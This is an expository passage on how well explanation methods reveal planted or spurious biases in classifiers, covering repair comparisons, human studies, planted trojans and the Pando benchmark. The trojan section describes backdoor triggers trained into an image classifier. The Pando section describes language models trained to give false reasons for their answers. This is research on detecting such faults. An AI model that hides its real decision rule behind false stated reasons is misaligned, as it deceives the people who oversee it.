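The ten latents in the second row come from the language model's first step, which turns each word into numbers. Switching them off raised accuracy for the worst group more than switching off all the later latents. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, which requires no latents, raised it further, but the classifier in that test read an earlier layer of the language model than the original classifier did. With the original layer, deleting the words gave an accuracy of 86.5 percent, slightly below the result of switching off all 55 latents.

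SHIFT may have correctly identified what the model relies on, but this test could not distinguish SHIFT from a list of gendered words that anyone could write. The keyword-based repairs for CelebA and Waterbirds have the same weakness. A harder test would use a bias that no short list of words captures, so that the repair would depend on what the explanation revealed about the model.

Failure to remove a bias is no easier to interpret, because the repair may be at fault. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on the same biased networks. Four of them received the correct group for each picture, so they did not depend on an explanation to find the bias:

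- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high errors.
- P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the cue from the network's internal representation.
- RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction.

The fifth, CFKD, does not need the groups. It generates counterfactual pictures that reverse the network's prediction, and a teacher checks whether the class has really changed. If the class has not changed, CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label. Rodríguez and colleagues count this same disagreement as a successful explanation, and here too the teacher has to be reliable. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data.

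The table gives the accuracy of the worst group before and after each repair.

| Cue | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Hospital colour | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |

Three of the repairs barely reduced the gender bias, even though it had been correctly identified. Group DRO worked well for hospital colour but not for the watermark. If a tester had used Group DRO to check an explanation that correctly named the watermark, the explanation would have seemed wrong.

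Small differences here mean little. The smallest group in the hair test set had 165 pictures, so DFR's apparent loss of 2.4 points is about four pictures. The researchers also had to choose settings using validation data with only two pictures in each of the smallest groups, and they consider those choices unreliable. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of nine datasets, but it benefited from a teacher trained on unbiased data, and Bender helped to develop it.

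Ravuru and Srivastava used removal to check their edit test. On IMDB, where the edits had not confirmed reliance on any pattern, they applied repairs to eight of the patterns. Accuracy barely changed with DFR, falling from 92.1 to 91.9 percent. On MNLI, the edits had confirmed that BERT relied on nine patterns. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. RoBERTa gained only 4.1 points, but it started at 74.5 percent and so had less room to improve.

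On CivilComments, they compared their patterns with the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels. After a repair with DFR, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8 percent with their confirmed patterns and 64.8 percent with the single words. Another repair method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the listed patterns. With that method, the single words did better, at 69.3 percent compared with 66.0 percent for the confirmed patterns. Ranking explanations by how well a repair works can therefore give different results for different repair methods, even with the same classifier and data.

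## Tests with people and automated investigators

A tester who edits an input or repairs a model must already suspect a particular bias. People who use explanation methods often have no particular bias in mind and hope the explanation will suggest one. Testers can imitate this situation by planting a bias without telling the investigator, who may be a person or another AI system, and then checking the investigator's findings against the planted bias.

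### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran a classic test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained image network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

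Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

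| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 15 students who missed the snow at first, at least 13 mentioned it the second time. Some of them might have done so without LIME, because being asked the same question again hints that there is something to find. The experiment had no control group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. The bias was also fairly easy to spot, since 12 students had already noticed the snow from the predictions alone.

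Another experiment in the paper used biases already present in the data. A collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism contains headers and author names that identify the group but don't help classify text from other sources. A classifier trained on these posts was right about 94.0 percent of held-out posts but only 57.3 percent of web pages on the same two subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading clues by hand and retrained it, the figures were 88.6 and 69.0 percent. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, although the other scored higher on held-out posts.

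Crowd workers also improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations for deletion. Its accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know these pages existed. This is evidence that explanations can reveal unlisted biases. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people missed the problems in this dataset even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. But the workers chose words that seemed irrelevant to religion, so they could catch an author's name but would miss a misleading word that sounded religious.

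### Predicting what a biased model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky test with control groups and a stricter measure of understanding, which was whether participants could predict the classifier's answers. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times. One control group never saw a heatmap, and another saw maps of the conspicuous parts of each photograph, computed without the classifier.

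The classifier was wrong about half of the husky and wolf pictures in the test, so people who relied only on recognising the animals would predict only half of its answers. Each method's score is its group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, combined over the three sessions. People with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 78, 86 and 84 percent of the answers in the three sessions, compared with 56, 66 and 63 percent for people without heatmaps, which gives Grad-CAM a score of 1.34.

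The researchers ran the same experiment on two other tasks, with about 240 participants for each of the three tasks. In one, the classifier distinguished leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the other, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant improvement over having no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
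|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hiding parts of the picture) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map computed without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Methods that did well on the snow task did not reliably do well on the others. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves, but it gave no significant help with leaves and had the lowest score for foxes. Across the six real methods, the correlation between the first two columns is only about 0.2, though six methods are too few for a precise estimate.

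Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox heatmaps failed because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. The location is enough to reveal that a model relies on snow, but not which feature of a fox's ear matters. In their data, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

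The study also compared the usefulness of explanations with their faithfulness, measured by the common method of deleting the most important pixels. The relation was weak at best and possibly negative. Colin and colleagues did not test recall of known biases in this way, but their result is a reason to check any automatic score against what people can do with the explanations.

### Known and unknown signals

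Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly compared known and unknown biases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a knee radiograph classifier and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They ask whether explanations would alert her to this.

They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and recognising ten breeds of dog. To plant a bias, they added a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. They call the tag and the stripes visible signals and the blur non-visible, meaning that people would not readily notice it.

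They then checked that each biased model relied on its signal. For a signal *c* that accompanies class *j*, the spurious score of model *f* is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where *x* is a picture without the signal. If a model puts 200 clean radiographs in other classes, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Models above 0.85 counted as biased. Models below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal and served as controls. This settles the question of reliance that makes so many misses on unaltered datasets ambiguous.

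The study covers four attribution methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation), TCAV, and influence functions, a form of training-example attribution. For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues made four comparisons, measuring how similar two images look on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Question | Explanation | Compared with |
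|---|---|---|
| Does the method find a known signal? | Biased model, picture with the signal | A map of the signal alone |
| Would it alert someone who doesn't know the signal? | Biased model, clean picture | Normal model, clean picture |
| Does it raise false alarms? | Normal model, picture with the signal | Biased model, same picture |
| Does a false alarm point to the signal? | Normal model, picture with the signal | A map of the signal alone |

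The heatmaps did fairly well with the tag on the first comparison. The next table gives this result for the biased models, then the result of the last comparison for the normal models.

| Method | Hands: biased, normal | Knees: biased, normal | Dogs: biased, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
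| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

Subtracting the score on the normal model, which serves as the control, from the score on the biased model leaves only 0.09 to 0.21 for hands and at most 0.07 for dogs. For dogs, plain gradients matched the tag better in the normal model than in the biased one. Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the biased models, so a recall test without a control would have ranked it first, but it also produced the strongest false alarms on the normal models. Its maps were among those that hardly changed when Adebayo's earlier study replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

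With the blurred background, the heatmaps of the biased models barely resembled the key, with similarity scores of 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. Some of the mismatch may be due to the key itself, as with the blurred borders on Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs. Even so, a user would have had little reason to suspect blur from these maps.

The second comparison, for unknown signals, is harder to interpret. If the biased and normal models have nearly the same heatmaps for clean pictures, the heatmaps can't alert the user to the signal. For models with the tag, Guided Backpropagation's maps were fairly similar, at 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps did change between models. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal. The similarity scores alone don't establish this, because they don't measure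 whether the difference would worry a user. The maps of two normal models might differ just as much, and a user with a single model has nothing to compare it with.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied pictures of them as concepts. It did not detect reliance on the blur even when given pictures of it, but it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the biased and normal models. They also considered ACE, which finds its own concepts by cutting pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

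Influence functions worked when the test picture contained the signal, because the most influential training pictures tended to contain it too. Someone who did not know about the signal would have chosen such a test picture only by chance. A common check on this method, the share of influential pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture, improved when the model was biased, so the check could make a user more confident in a defective model.

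### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median answers.

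| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the biased model, with a median rating of 2. Without a warning, the median was 3, the middle of the scale, for every kind of explanation. It was 4 for people who saw only predictions, and the researchers report the differences from this control group as statistically significant. The explanations therefore made unwarned people less willing to recommend the biased model, but did not lead them to reject it.

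Some of this caution was a response to the model itself. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, unwarned people gave the biased model a median rating one point lower than the normal one. With influential training pictures, they gave both models a 3, so these pictures apparently made them cautious about any model. The ratings also don't show how many people could name the signal, and an engineer would need to know the signal to fix the classifier.

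The study's overall conclusion is that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible signal if the user already knows about the signal. This seriously limits recall as a test of explanation methods, because the tester in a recall test has that knowledge. She applies the method to pictures that contain the signal, asks about the class associated with it, and knows what to look for in the result.

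A simple formula, again from elementary probability, separates her contribution from the method's. An investigator who doesn't know the bias has to choose an input and a class for which it shows. The method then has to report it, and the investigator has to understand the report. If these steps succeed with probabilities *a*, *s* and *u*, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, then

$$P(\text{discovery}) = a \cdot s \cdot u.$$

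A recall test measures *s*, because the tester's knowledge makes *a* and *u* close to 1. Suppose one method reports 90 percent of the biases in the pictures it explains but leaves the user to choose the pictures, so that *a* is 0.2. Another reports only 60 percent but selects a varied set of pictures, which raises *a* to 0.6. If *u* is 0.5 for both, users discover a bias 9 percent of the time with the first method and 18 percent with the second, although the first has the higher recall. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar advantage in their newsgroup experiments, where people did better with a varied selection of posts than with a random one.

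*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion about unknown signals. It presents a way to compare all types of explanation methods in this setting, and its subtitle states that some may be effective.

### Trojans in an image classifier

A method that constructs its own inputs depends less on the chance of picking the right one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested such methods, known as feature synthesis, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. These methods start from a class and generate a picture or patch that pushes the classifier towards it. If the classifier has learned to label anything with a fork as a cicada, the result for "cicada" should look something like a fork.

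The biases in this test were trojans, which are associations between a trigger and an output that someone has deliberately trained into a network. Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a classifier with 1,000 classes by altering at most about one in 1,500 training pictures for each trojan. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
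|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | The look of jellybeans makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82 to 100% |
| Object already in the picture | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

Before turning to feature synthesis, the researchers tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each heatmap matched the position of the patch. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

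They then tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones with 1,000 people. Each person saw the output of one method, or of all nine together, and picked each trojan's trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. No single method enabled people to identify the triggers more than 50 percent of the time. People who saw the output of all nine methods did best, but their lead was not statistically significant.

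Even a success rate of 50 percent would overstate how many people had recognised the trigger. If a fraction *k* recognised it and everyone else guessed at random among the eight options, the expected share of correct answers would be $k + (1-k)/8$, so 50 percent correct would mean that about 43 percent had recognised it. Describing the trigger without a list of options would be even harder.

No method worked for the style triggers. These changed the model's answer at least 82 percent of the time, so the model clearly relied on them, and a weak association can't explain the failure. Low scores on the objects are weaker evidence against the methods. A fork changed the answer in only 31 percent of pictures, and a weak association may leave little for a synthesis method to find. Casper and colleagues expect trojans to be easier to find than real faults, because training tends to make the association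 between trigger and output particularly strong.

An automated version of the survey that used CLIP instead of people was less accurate and less consistent. The researchers therefore recommend human trials for now, although these are expensive.

### Asking the model

An investigator studying a language model can also ask the model for its reasons. If the model answers truthfully, the investigator may find the bias this way and wrongly credit the explanation method. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and present a benchmark designed to control for it.

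They trained 720 copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The questions are about buying a car, choosing a film, or violating a safety policy. Every input has ten named fields, such as colour or horsepower, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule as a reason. Another third learned to give a false reason that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to give reasons.

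The investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the answers of the model being explained, plus the output of at most one explanation method, and proposes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers that it predicts correctly. The baseline uses the ten examples alone. To ask the model for a reason, the researchers start its reply with its answer and the word "because", and let it continue.

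Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a method can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's stated reason, *W* the method's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. For the best possible investigator, the gain in accuracy from having *W* is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where *I* measures how much *W* reveals about the answer that the other information does not. If the stated reason already gives the whole rule, *I* is zero and the method can't help. An actual investigator could still benefit, for instance if the method's output drew attention to a pattern it had overlooked in the examples.

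| Information in addition to the ten examples | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
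| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models for their reasons worked better than any method that examines their internals when those reasons were true, but slightly worse than not asking when they were false. Only the two methods that use gradients beat the baseline in all three columns. Plain gradients beat it by 2.6 to 2.9 points, and relevance patching, which scores how relevant each field is to the answer, beat it by 3.7 to 6.4 points. The other three methods were sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words; and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another. Their results ranged from 2.3 points below the baseline to 0.5 above it. The 90 percent confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so the smaller differences may be chance.

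The gains from gradients look less impressive next to the results of a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without looking inside the model. The program scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent, about as good as plain gradients, though it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree. The language-model investigator had evidently left some of the information in the examples unused. A newer investigator than GPT-5.1 might use both that information and the tools better.

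The benchmark also scores how well the proposed rule names the right fields. This score, called F1, combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For models without training in reasons, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 percent but accuracy by only 4.7 points. The gap was largest for rules with four fields, where F1 rose by 22.7 points and accuracy by 3.6. The investigator often identified which fields mattered but not the thresholds or how the fields combined. A method can therefore be good at identifying the attributes a model relies on but of little help in predicting what the model will do.

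To see why the other methods failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several of them gave to five fields of the car models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2 percent for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47 percent of the variation depended on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

Pando gives the investigator a complete list of the ten fields that might be in the secret rule, and Casper's participants had eight options. A person inspecting an ordinary image classifier has no such list. A more realistic test would have investigators describe a planted bias in their own words, without any options, and check each description by editing the inputs. Comparing the results with the same methods' recall scores would show whether recall predicts how well a method helps investigators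 discover biases.
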